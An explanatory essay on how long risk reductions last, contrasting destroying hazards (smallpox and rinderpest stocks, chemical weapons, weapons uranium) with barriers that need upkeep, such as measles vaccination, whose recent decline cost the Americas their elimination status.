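# How long reductions in risk last: hazard removal, barrier maintenance and persisting knowledge

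## What it means for a risk reduction to last

Measures that reduce a risk differ in how long their effect lasts. Some destroy a dangerous thing, such as a chemical weapon. Others work only while people keep doing something, such as vaccinating infants or inspecting factories. Many, such as bombing an enrichment plant, leave behind people who know how to bring the danger back.

Hazard removal reduces risk by destroying a dangerous thing or making it unusable. For example, once a state incinerates its nerve agent shells, nobody needs to guard them and no later government can fire them.

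A measles vaccination programme, by contrast, has to continue because the virus still circulates elsewhere and each year's infants have yet to be vaccinated. The population stays protected only as long as clinics keep buying doses and parents keep bringing their children. This is barrier maintenance, in which the danger remains and people are protected only while someone maintains a barrier against it.

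An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium, for reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, for bombs. Air strikes can wreck its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium. If the engineers who built and ran them survive, they can build more. Their know-how is an example of persisting knowledge, which survives a reduction in risk and lets people make the dangerous thing again.

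### Hazards, barriers and durability

A hazard is a thing or process that can cause the harm in question, such as a virus, a warhead or a capable AI system. When people can find and count a hazard, the existing quantity is called the hazard stock. Tonnes of nerve agent in a bunker are a hazard stock, but a virus spreading among millions of people is not, because no one can find and count all of it.

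A barrier is anything that stands between a hazard and harm, such as a vaccine programme, a treaty, a lock or a safeguard on an AI model. Safety engineers disagree about how broadly to define the word. A literature review, *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*, traces the idea to the physician William Haddon in 1973 and to James Reason, who later described hard and soft "defences". Hard defences are physical. Soft defences include regulations, procedures and training, and one researcher covered in the review, Harms-Ringdahl, would not count these as barriers. The broader definition suits questions about duration because a treaty and a lock can both stop working when neglected.

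Durability is how long a reduction in risk lasts, which is separate from how large the reduction is. An air strike may cut a country's output of enriched uranium to zero, but if the engineers need two years to rebuild, that large reduction lasts about two years. Burning a few old shells out of a large arsenal reduces risk only slightly, but the reduction may be permanent.

Durability also differs from tractability, which is how much risk a given effort removes. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) describes an American television campaign for seat belts that would have cost about seven million dollars to run nationally. Researchers tested it in a community with two television cables by showing the messages to viewers on only one. The messages did not increase belt use, so the effort removed almost no risk and left no gain that could last. A measure can also remove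 a lot of risk with little effort but not last. For example, a minister can halt a weapons production line with a signature, and a successor can restart it the same way.

A risk reduction is strictly irreversible if no later action could undo it. This is a much higher standard than durability, and almost nothing meets it. Incinerating a nerve agent destroys that stock permanently, but chemists can synthesise more. It is more useful to ask how much time, money and skill it would take to restore the hazard, and whether anyone kept samples or has a reason to start again.

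### Where in the chain of harm a measure acts

Sorting protective measures by what they do to a hazard owes much to research on injuries. Haddon, an American physician who led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argued in the early 1960s that injuries have causal agents just as infections do. The psychologist James Gibson had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier. For most injuries the agent is energy, such as mechanical energy in a car crash, thermal energy in a burn or electrical energy in an electrocution. The car or the power line only carries it, much as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite. Anyone who accepts this can look for ways to interrupt each step between the build-up of energy and the wound.

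Haddon published a list of ten such interruptions in "On the Escape of Tigers" (1970) and developed it in *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies* (1973). The 1973 version concerned energy, and its first strategy was "preventing the marshalling of the energy in the first place" (quoted in Runyan and Baker, 2009, *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*). By 1980 Haddon had reworded the list to cover environmental hazards of every kind, including weapons, toxins, disease-causing microbes and regimes that wage war. The table paraphrases his 1980 version, from *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, and includes some of his examples.

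| | Strategy | Haddon's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent the creation of the hazard | Not producing plutonium or thalidomide |
| 2 | Create less of it | Lower vehicle speeds, less lead in paint |
| 3 | Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists | Pasteurising milk, impounding nuclear waste |
| 4 | Change the rate or location of its release | Brakes, reactor control rods |
| 5 | Separate it from people or property in time or space | Evacuation, isolating people with communicable diseases |
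| 6 | Put a material barrier in between | Surgeons' gloves, containment structures |
| 7 | Change the hazard's basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away on impact |
| 8 | Make people or property more resistant | Immunisation, earthquake-resistant buildings |
| 9 | Begin to counter the damage already done | Rescuing the shipwrecked, freeing trapped miners |
| 10 | Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate | Physical rehabilitation, rebuilding after fires |

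The list runs from before a hazard exists to after it has done its damage. Haddon described it as an aid to thinking about the available options, not a ranking, and warned that it gives no formula for choosing among them in a specific case.

Haddon did not sort the strategies by how long they last, and their order is a poor guide to that. Where a country has reactors and trained chemists, somebody has to keep enforcing a decision never to produce plutonium, so the ban is itself a barrier that needs maintenance, even though it sounds like the most permanent option. A timbered mine roof comes further down the list but may stand for years with only occasional inspection. Destroying a hazard that already exists, which is the central case of hazard removal, has no separate entry. The closest example is pasteurisation, which kills microbes already in the milk and which Haddon lists under preventing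 release.

A second distinction of Haddon's bears more directly on durability. He called a protective measure active if it requires much action from the individuals it protects, and passive if it requires none. Purifying a city's water supply is passive, while telling residents to boil their own water is active. An airbag is also passive, since it requires no action from the driver. Haddon expected passive measures to work much better, and early experience with seat belts supports him. Baker and Haddon report that reminder buzzers and lights, added to 1972 car models in the United States, had no substantial effect on belt use, because most people found ways around them. The 1974 models had a device that prevented the car from starting until front-seat occupants had handled their belts in a set sequence. About half of the drivers with this device wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars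 without it.

A measure that is passive for the person it protects may still require constant work from others. A household that drinks purified water does nothing, but the waterworks needs staff, chemicals and a budget every year. Haddon preferred vaccination to closing swimming pools as a way to prevent polio, partly because vaccination "does not require continuing behavioral change". A vaccinated child has nothing more to do, but the health service still has to reach the next year's children. Judging how long a risk reduction will last therefore means counting the work of institutions as well as the effort of individuals.

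### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety has its own scheme, and this one is a ranking. The *Hierarchy of Controls* published by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has five levels, which employers should work through from the top:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
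2. Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing inks in place of solvent-based ones.
3. Engineering controls, such as ventilation and protective barriers, keep the hazard from reaching workers.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on access.
5. Personal protective equipment includes gloves, hard hats and respirators.

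The argument for this order is largely about human behaviour. According to NIOSH, the first three levels control exposure without significant human interaction, while administrative controls and protective equipment need "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". A respirator protects a worker who wears it correctly every time, and the employer has to inspect it, replace it when it wears out and train people to use it. Engineering controls also tend to cost less to operate over the long term, though they can cost more at the start, while protective equipment that looks cheap can become expensive when many workers use it every day.

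Elimination can be the hardest measure to introduce into an existing process, and is often simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. The most durable measure may therefore be available only before people have built their work around the hazard. With substitution, the replacement may also bring new dangers.

Critics object that the ranking rests more on reasoning than on measured results. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, point out that such hierarchies rank measures by their "presumed" effectiveness. They identify three underlying assumptions: that incidents come from exposure to hazards, so eliminating the hazard works best; that humans are fallible, so measures that do not depend on them are stronger; and that stronger measures are harder to design and introduce.

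Liberati and two colleagues examined 42 safety measures that clinical teams had planned in four British hospitals. They classed 35 as administrative, six as engineering controls and one as a substitution, so most of the measures were weak by NIOSH's ranking. They suggest that the problem may lie with the ranking. Training can mean a lecture or an immersive group simulation, and the ranking puts both on the same low level. They also note that it leaves out how measures "become embedded and sustained over time", which one would need to know to judge how long their effects last. The study classified the measures but did not compare their effects on patients, so it gives reason to doubt the ranking in hospitals but does not show that a different order would be right.

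Evidence from other workplaces is more favourable to the hierarchy. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions. Engineering controls, which in this review included elimination and substitution, reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when workers did not have to decide to use them. Training alone was ineffective. The reviewers concluded that the results agree with the hierarchy, although they rated only about a third of the studies as high quality and found too little evidence on administrative controls. Because they put the top three levels into one category, their main result cannot confirm that elimination reduces injuries more than a good machine guard does.

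The order also has exceptions. *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain*, a review of ways to protect workers from heat, found that cooling the environment worked best, which fits the hierarchy. Clothing came second, although as protective equipment it belongs at the bottom.

These findings make the hierarchy a reasonable first guess about which measures prevent the most injuries at work, but they are weaker evidence about durability. A study that counts injuries over a limited follow-up period can show that a machine guard outperforms a training course without showing which will still be working in twenty years. The case for expecting the guard to last longer rests mostly on the argument about ongoing effort, which is plausible but needs checking against cases with a longer history.

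### State risk and transition risk

How long a protection needs to last depends partly on the kind of risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* separates state risks from step risks and credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though it notes some earlier mentions.

A state risk is one that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, such as the risk of an asteroid impact. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. This gives people a reason to reduce state risks early.

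A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving from one situation to another. The entry suggests the development of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example. The danger begins when the transition begins, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Neither hurrying nor delaying should be the default, because the right pace depends on the particular risk.

How long a barrier needs to hold depends on the kind of risk. A barrier against a state risk has to hold for as long as the situation continues, and a five-year lapse exposes people to five years of danger. If the risk is a transition risk, the barrier is needed only until the transition is over, and lasting longer doesn't reduce that risk any further. The same technology can pose both kinds of risk. Introducing a new kind of AI system may be dangerous in itself, and once such systems are in wide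 use, somebody could misuse one in any given year.

### How the three types fit together

No single author appears to have proposed the division into hazard removal, barrier maintenance and persisting knowledge. Haddon's strategies and the hierarchy of controls distinguish dealing with a hazard at its source from shielding people from it. The hierarchy adds the idea that some measures need continuing effort, and Bostrom's distinction adds the element of time. None of these covers know-how that outlasts the measure. That idea comes from studies of weapons programmes, which pay particular attention to tacit knowledge, the skill people pass on through practice and training.

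Hazard removal and barrier maintenance are ways of reducing a risk, whereas persisting knowledge is something a reduction leaves behind, so one gain can belong under two headings. The strike on the enrichment plant removed a hazard but left the knowledge of how to rebuild the plant. Burning the nerve agent did the same if the state still employs the chemists who made it, and the two gains then differ mainly in how long it would take to start again.

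## Destroying the hazard itself

A measure counts as hazard removal only if the hazard stock can no longer cause harm, even if everyone stops guarding and inspecting it. Locking a nerve agent shell in a bunker does not qualify, because anyone who breaks the lock has a working weapon.

Passing the test settles the matter only for the items people destroyed. Whether the overall risk stays low depends on what else exists and what people can still make. A removal is likely to last if it meets four conditions:

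1. The stock is finite, and people know where all of it is. This fails when a laboratory forgets what is in its freezers, an army buries shells without keeping a map, or a government hides part of its arsenal.
2. Someone other than the owner can verify the destruction. An inspector at an incinerator can count the shells that go in but learns nothing about shells the owner never delivered. Checks on a declared stock can therefore be excellent while the rest goes unchecked.
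3. The hazard does not regrow by itself. Metals and nerve agents never do, but a virus that survives in a wild animal can spread back to people.
4. Making the hazard again is slow or costly. This can stop being true years after the destruction, as equipment gets cheaper and techniques spread.

The attempt to eradicate yellow fever failed because the virus also infected forest monkeys, from which it could return to people. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in the World Health Organization's history of smallpox eradication, describes how a Rockefeller Foundation commission agreed in 1915 to help eradicate yellow fever worldwide. The plan assumed that people caught it only from one species of mosquito, *Aedes aegypti*, that had bitten a sick person, so clearing a few centres of infection would end the disease for good. However, researchers in Colombia had already seen people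 catch yellow fever in the forest in 1907. Experts dismissed a second outbreak there in 1916 as a misdiagnosis because they could not find the mosquito. Surveys later found antibodies to the virus in forest monkeys in Africa and South America. Getting rid of the mosquito could still protect towns, but it could not eradicate the virus.

### Smallpox and rinderpest

The smallpox campaign looked for an animal source of the disease. Variola, the smallpox virus, can infect monkeys, and in one experiment it passed from monkey to monkey up to six times before dying out. Field workers investigated thousands of outbreaks in Africa and south-eastern Asia. They could not explain every outbreak, but they never traced one to an animal.

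The campaign ended the spread of the smallpox virus between people. At the start nobody could have counted the virus in circulation, but as cases became rare, workers could trace each outbreak to its source and stop it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Before certifying that the disease had gone, international experts required evidence that each affected country had been free of cases for at least two years. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. WHO's expert groups had defined eradication as the end of illness caused by the virus, which left open what to do with laboratory samples. The samples were a practical concern because two people in Birmingham, England, had caught smallpox in 1978 in cases linked to a laboratory.

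By the end of 1983 all known samples of the smallpox virus were in two collections, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at a Moscow institute. The Russian collection moved in 1994 to VECTOR, a state virology centre in Siberia. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) put the collections at about 450 samples in Atlanta and 120 at VECTOR. The World Health Assembly scheduled their destruction for 30 June 1999 and, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), has postponed it ever since.

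The possibility of hidden samples complicated the decision over whether to destroy the known collections. Many countries that had suffered from smallpox most recently wanted to destroy them, even though this would give "no absolute guarantee" that no other virus existed. In 1995 advisers to the US government also supported eventual destruction, but recommended waiting because terrorists or a hostile state might use unregistered virus. They wanted researchers to work on drugs, vaccines and animal models first, which they thought should take three to five years. In January 1999, five of the nine members of a WHO committee voted for immediate destruction, two for destruction after a further review and two for keeping the virus indefinitely.

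The research has since run far longer than those advisers intended. Regulators had already approved two smallpox drugs when WHO's advisory committee met in November 2021, and the committee noted that the research programme was meeting its objectives (WHO, 2022). In 2024 the Assembly nevertheless endorsed keeping the virus, with another review due by 2029 (WHO, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*). Destroying the two collections would now achieve less than it would have in 1986, when a WHO committee first recommended it, because scientists can engineer the virus (National Academies, *Action Needed to Improve U.S. Smallpox Readiness and Diagnostics, Vaccines, and Therapeutics*, 2024).

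Rinderpest, or cattle plague, is the only infectious disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) declared the world free of it in 2011, ten years after the last confirmed outbreak. Far more laboratories had kept samples of rinderpest than of smallpox. In a 2011 survey of 150 countries, 44 laboratories in 35 countries reported holding material containing the rinderpest virus. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number had fallen to 14 institutes in 12 countries by 2021.

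That is good progress, but the count depends heavily on what laboratories report. Budke's team interviewed representatives of 11 of the 14 institutes, and several directors did not know exactly what was in their own stores. Two of the six institutes that held the virus without international approval had no plans to destroy it or hand it over. Michael Baron, a rinderpest expert at the Pirbright Institute in Britain, said in comments carried by Feedstuffs that an accidental laboratory escape posed the biggest risk of the disease returning. WOAH reported that by its 2025 assembly the number of institutions had fallen to 12, eight of them approved.

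Officials have gone further towards giving up rinderpest virus than smallpox virus. WOAH's draft resolution *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026) classes strains collected from animals in the field as non-essential and calls for their destruction. Laboratories would keep only vaccines, the strains used in them and material for producing more. A practical reason to keep these is that vaccinating cattle against a related disease of sheep and goats does not protect them from rinderpest. Approved facilities must report their inventories and pay for regular inspections by WOAH and FAO. However, the draft would let six facilities keep storing virus other than vaccine for three more years.

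Some laboratories record the virus's genetic sequence before destroying their samples. The sequence could help trace a future outbreak, but scientists could also use it to rebuild the virus even after every sample had been destroyed.

### Chemical weapons and weapons uranium

Nerve agents and mustard gas cannot reproduce, and inspectors can count shells as they enter a furnace. In July 2023, workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared chemical munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. This brought the total destroyed since 1997 to 72,304.34 tonnes, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, 2023). Eight states had declared these weapons, according to India's national authority for the convention (NACWC).

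OPCW inspectors stay at a destruction plant continuously, watch the process on closed-circuit television and examine the records. Within 30 days of finishing, the state must certify that it has destroyed everything it declared, and the OPCW confirms the amount destroyed.

The convention lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medical and protective purposes. Old shells and weapons that armies abandoned abroad still need to be found and destroyed. Four countries had not joined the convention in 2023. The figure of 72,304.34 tonnes covers only what governments declared, and some states may have kept secret reserves, as This Is Beirut reported when the United States finished destroying its stockpile.

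In Syria, the gap between declared and actual weapons mattered within a few years. After the government joined the convention in 2013, other countries helped remove about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The OPCW later announced that contractors had destroyed the last of the declared stock, 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride (The New Arab, *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*). In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, which the government denied. The sarin could have come from an undeclared stock or from new production, and either could have happened even if inspectors had counted the declared weapons correctly.

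Another way to remove a hazard is to dilute it, as Russia did with weapons uranium. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy power-station fuel that Russia would make by diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads. Deliveries ended in 2013. At about 25 kilograms per warhead, a common rule of thumb, the original uranium was enough for 20,000 warheads.

Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, while fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 per cent. Russian plants reduced the concentration by blending in uranium that contained very little of it. For example, a plant can bring one kilogram of weapons uranium down to 4.4 per cent by adding 29.5 kilograms of uranium at 1.5 per cent:

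(1 × 90 + 29.5 × 1.5) ÷ 30.5 ≈ 4.4

At that ratio 500 tonnes of weapons uranium makes about 15,000 tonnes of fuel, close to the roughly 14,400 tonnes that Russia delivered.

Blending alone is partly reversible. Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade goes into reaching the first few per cent of enrichment, so a country with an enrichment plant could return the blended fuel to weapons grade with much less work than starting from ore. Shipping the fuel to the United States and using it in power reactors made re-enrichment far less practical.

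American monitors visited the Russian plants and used instruments to measure the uranium as it was blended. They could confirm that weapons-grade uranium had become fuel, but they could not watch Russian technicians take the warheads apart, so the evidence that the uranium came from warheads was less direct. Russia also kept thousands of warheads and several hundred tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and no outsider had a full inventory. Because Russia could make more bombs without replacing the uranium it had sold, the programme did more to reduce the material that someone could steal or reuse than to limit Russia's ability to build weapons.

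### Destruction, storage and disablement

A retired nuclear warhead is one that a country's armed forces no longer plan to use. It may remain intact in a guarded store for years before technicians dismantle it. During that time, a government could return it to service by replacing parts that age, such as the tritium gas that boosts the explosion, and fitting it to a missile or bomber. Retirement reduces the number of warheads ready for use, but the hazard still exists. Protection depends on guards and on a political decision to keep the warhead out of service, so retirement is barrier maintenance, even if officials describe it as a disarmament gain.

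Dismantling nuclear weapons removes more of the hazard, but the plutonium or enriched uranium may remain. The United States stores plutonium cores from dismantled warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas, and South Africa kept the uranium from the six bombs it took apart. Producing these materials is usually the slowest part of building a bomb, so a government that has kept them can rebuild much faster than one starting without them.

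Disabling a hazard makes it unusable but leaves something that people might repair. Removing the fuses from artillery shells disables them, but if the fuses are stored in the next building, the shells may be usable again within an afternoon. Crushing the shells and burning their contents leaves nothing to repair. Disabling an item is as good as destroying it when restoring it would take about as long as making a new one. If repair would be much quicker, the repair time is a better guide to how long the reduction in risk would last once somebody decided to reverse it.

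The two smallpox collections are also in storage, and keeping them safe takes continuing work. In April 2021 one of the CDC's long-term freezers failed. Staff moved the samples to another freezer and returned them in August after repairing the first. WHO is supposed to inspect each collection every two years, but its *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic delayed one inspection, and WHO then postponed it again because inspectors were not available. Inspectors have since returned to both sites, and at the CDC in spring 2026 they found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). A missed inspection need not cause an accident, but destroying the samples would remove the need for inspections.

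### One forgotten vial

Suppose that every laboratory with known samples of a deadly human virus destroys them while inspectors watch, but a vial of live virus that appears in no inventory remains in a freezer.

Something similar happened with smallpox in 2014, when staff clearing a laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials labelled "variola" three decades after the last known samples had supposedly gone to the two official collections. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s, according to CIDRAP's *Decades-old smallpox samples turn up in federal lab*. The laboratory was on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) but had belonged to the Food and Drug Administration since 1972. Tests detected smallpox DNA, according to Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*, and the headline of Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* described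 the virus as live.

Rinderpest has also turned up unexpectedly in samples that would not appear on even an accurate list of vials labelled "rinderpest". An approved laboratory analysed its samples of the related sheep and goat virus and found rinderpest in one of them. Budke and colleagues report that the contamination probably happened in the late 1990s, when staff were working with both viruses. The laboratory destroyed all the contaminated samples and found no evidence that it had sent any elsewhere.

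In the imagined case, destroying the known samples removes every risk that came from them. Researchers can no longer infect themselves while working with them, and nobody can steal them. This could be a substantial gain, since CDC researchers used smallpox virus 28 times in 2021 and each use created some opportunity for a mistake.

The number of vials destroyed is a poor measure of how much the risk falls. If laboratories destroy 570 of 571 samples, they eliminate 99.8 per cent of the stock, but not necessarily 99.8 per cent of the risk. Trained staff handled the known samples in secure laboratories. The forgotten vial is rarely touched, but the person who eventually picks it up may have no protective equipment and may not know what it contains.

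Suppose, for illustration, that the known samples had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak each year and the forgotten vial had a 1 in 100,000 chance. Destroying the known samples would then remove about 99 per cent of the yearly risk. But if builders were about to clear out the room with the freezer, the vial's chance for that year might also be 1 in 1,000, and destroying the known samples would only halve the risk. Nobody has real figures for these risks. A National Academies report on research with live smallpox virus called the probability that the virus would re-emerge from clandestine stocks "as yet unquantifiable".

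The remaining risk depends first on whether someone finds the vial and recognises it. Good inventories help, as does making a named person responsible for each freezer. A review described in The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* found that nobody in Bethesda had full responsibility for the storage space and that no policy required staff to catalogue abandoned samples. Waiting for the virus to die is also unsafe if samples from the 1950s could still be live some sixty years later.

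It also matters whether people could obtain the virus some other way. If a skilled laboratory can make it from a published sequence, finding and destroying the vial prevents an accident with that vial but does little to stop a capable attacker.

The harm a release would cause depends on how many people are immune, and eradication tends to reduce that number. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination once the disease had gone, which spared people the vaccine's side effects but left later generations without protection. WHO's advisory committee heard in 2021 that the organisation held 2.8 million doses of smallpox vaccine, that countries had pledged another 27 million and that production capacity was declining worldwide. The same release could therefore cause a much larger outbreak today than in the 1970s, when many more people had been vaccinated.

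## Protections that last only while they are kept up

Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox once nobody could catch it any more, but they have to keep vaccinating against measles. All barriers need continued maintenance like this, and how soon a neglected one fails depends on the upkeep it needs.

### How much upkeep a barrier needs

Some barriers need people to act every day, such as the guards at a warhead store or the operators of a waterworks. If the guards go home, the store is exposed the same night. Vaccination also needs constant work, but its protection would fade more slowly. If every clinic closed, most people would stay immune for years, but the number of unprotected children would grow with each year's births until an outbreak could spread.

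Other barriers, such as fire doors and emergency generators, work unattended between inspections. However, hinges seize and batteries run down, so somebody has to test the equipment from time to time.

A law or treaty with no end date may not need renewal. It stays in force until somebody repeals it or withdraws, which takes votes and time. Inaction therefore keeps the law in place, whereas a vaccination programme lapses without continued work. However, a law can remain in force after it has stopped providing the intended protection. A pesticide ban, for example, does little once inspections stop.

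One protection often needs several kinds of upkeep. American states require vaccination for school entry under laws that stay in force without renewal, but nurses still have to give the doses, and officials have to survey coverage each year to see whether the laws are working.

### Ways in which barriers fail

Expiry is the most predictable way for these protections to fail. A fixed-term treaty ends on a known date unless its members agree to extend or replace it, so any one member can let it lapse by doing nothing.

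A state leaves a treaty by deciding to, and it usually has to give notice first. Notice gives other governments time to respond, but the state can still leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

Underfunding is harder to see because the rule and the responsible agency both remain in place. A health department that loses staff may shorten its clinic hours, and the families who find it hardest to attend are likely to drop out first. Drift can happen even with a steady budget. Each year a few more parents decline a vaccine or a few more supervisors skip a check, and no single year's change looks large enough to act on.

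People also evade barriers that remain formally in place. Some American drivers found ways around seat belt reminders in the 1970s, and a government does the same when it declares only part of its chemical arsenal.

A barrier's success can also cause it to fail, because people stop seeing the harm it prevents and notice its cost more than its benefit. Sri Lanka recorded only 17 malaria cases in 1963, after years of spraying houses with insecticide. But the mosquitoes and the parasite were still there, and after the country wound down its spraying, cases rose to hundreds of thousands by the end of the decade.

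### Failures that nobody notices

Some barriers can fail without anyone noticing. A broken emergency generator looks the same as a working one until the power fails or someone tests it. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for the fraction of time such a barrier is not working.

Suppose that a barrier fails at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) times a year and that someone tests it every τ (tau) years. If λτ is small, the chance that it fails between two tests is about λτ. A failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average the barrier stays broken for half of it, or τ/2 years, before the next test reveals the fault. The expected time out of action in each interval is therefore λτ × τ/2. Dividing by the length of the interval, τ, gives:

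share of time out of action ≈ λτ/2

A generator that fails once in ten years on average has a failure rate λ of 0.1 a year. With yearly tests it is out of action about 0.1 × 1/2 = 5 per cent of the time, or 18 days a year. With tests every two years the figure is about 10 per cent. The generator fails equally often on both schedules, so all the extra risk comes from discovering failures later.

The short formula slightly overstates the average probability that the protection has failed. The exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/λτ, gives 4.8 and 9.4 per cent for the same two cases. The gap grows as tests become rarer. With one test in ten years, the short formula gives 50 per cent and the exact one gives 37 per cent.

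WHO's inspectors went more than four and a half years between visits to the Russian smallpox collection, instead of two. Suppose a safety system there fails once in ten years on average and only a WHO visit would reveal the fault. The system would be out of action about 9 per cent of the time with a two-year interval between visits, and about 20 per cent with the longer one. The laboratory's own staff also check its equipment, so the real figures should be lower.

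The calculation assumes that tests find every fault and that someone repairs it at once. If repairs take six months, the generator is out of action for roughly another 5 per cent of the time. A barrier whose failure everyone can see has no hidden period, so each outage lasts only as long as people take to restore it.

### Measles vaccination in the United States

A barrier against measles has to weaken only a little before it fails. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. For measles, a common estimate is 12 to 18. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas, gives the same upper figure in Texas Border Business' *United States and Mexico Lose Measles Elimination Status Amid Continued Outbreaks* (2026).

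If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects R0 × (1 − p) other people on average. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, which happens when p exceeds 1 − 1/R0. The immunity threshold is therefore about 92 per cent if R0 is 12 and about 94 per cent if it is 18. WHO recommends giving two doses to 95 per cent of people.

In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2 per cent of American kindergarten pupils had received the required doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. By 2025–26 the figure had fallen to 92.4 per cent, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). All but 11 states were below 95 per cent.

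The fall of 2.8 percentage points raised the share of children without the full course from 4.8 to 7.6 per cent, an increase of more than half. Two doses are 97 per cent effective, so fewer children are immune than are vaccinated. The table shows what this would mean if the whole population had the same immunity as these pupils and people mixed evenly. It counts children without the full course as unprotected.

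| | 2019–20 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| Immune (coverage × 0.97) | 92.3% | 89.6% |
| New infections per case if R0 is 12 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| New infections per case if R0 is 18 | 1.38 | 1.87 |

With the lower value of R0, the decline is enough to turn shrinking outbreaks into growing ones. With the higher value, even the earlier coverage would have been too low to make outbreaks shrink. In real populations, unlike in this model, many adults have immunity from earlier vaccination or infection, and unvaccinated children tend to live near one another. In a school with 80 per cent coverage, one case would lead to about 2.7 others even if R0 were only 12 and average national coverage were high.

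The decline in vaccination came from parents' choices. Georgetown Center for Children and Families reports that medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so the whole rise is in exemptions for religious or personal reasons. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) puts the share of pupils exempt from at least one vaccine at 4.2 per cent, up from 3.6 per cent a year earlier. About 280,000 pupils had no record of completing the MMR course, though some may have had the doses.

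The CDC publishes coverage every year, so the barrier had the regular tests that the λτ/2 formula calls for, but the formula also assumes that people repair what a test finds. CDC (2026) described a 0.1 per cent decline in the latest figures and said that overall rates remained high. Both statements are defensible for a single year, so drift is hard to stop when people look at one year at a time.

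### How four countries lost measles elimination

Eliminating a disease means ending its continuous spread within a country or region, while eradicating it means ending it everywhere. A country that has eliminated measles still gets imported cases, but their spread dies out. PAHO withdraws elimination status when the same lineage of the virus has circulated continuously for at least 12 months.

The Americas first gained measles elimination status as a region in 2016, lost it through outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil, and regained it in 2024. The region lost it again about a year later, in November 2025, when PAHO (2025) announced that measles had become re-established in Canada. On 17 November 2026 PAHO withdrew elimination status from the United States, which had held it for 26 years, and from Mexico and Bolivia.

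The annual totals for 2025 in the table come from PAHO (2026), and the 2026 figures are from PAHO's May update.

| | Confirmed cases in 2025 | Confirmed cases in the first 20 weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,242 | 1,952 |
| Mexico | 6,428 | 10,920 |
| Bolivia | 597 | 70 |
| Canada | 5,436 | 1,018 |
| Guatemala | 1 | 6,209 |
| All of the Americas | 14,891 | 20,521 |

The United States had recorded 5,412 measles cases in 2026 by 12 November, according to CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades*. Texas Border Business reports that the Americas as a whole had recorded 58,213 cases and 82 deaths by 13 November.

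Elimination status is a poor guide to an outbreak's severity. Bolivia lost it in a year when its cases fell sharply, because the status depends on how long a lineage has circulated. Guatemala went from one case to more than six thousand and was not on November's list. The status also lags behind events. The American outbreak, which began in Texas on 20 January 2025, reached the 12-month mark ten months before PAHO announced its decision. Erica Schwartz, the CDC's director, told reporters that vaccination protects Americans and the designation does not. That is correct, but losing the designation is evidence that vaccination had left gaps.

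Gaps in vaccination are concentrated in particular groups. Canada's public health agency said the country's measles outbreak had persisted mainly in under-vaccinated communities (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, 2025, *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades*). Across the Americas, 22 of the 29 people who died of measles in 2025 were Indigenous.

Success in controlling measles had also weakened the response to it. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told CNA that the United States needs to teach young doctors to recognise measles because they may never have seen it in training. If a doctor misses a first case, the virus has time to spread to others.

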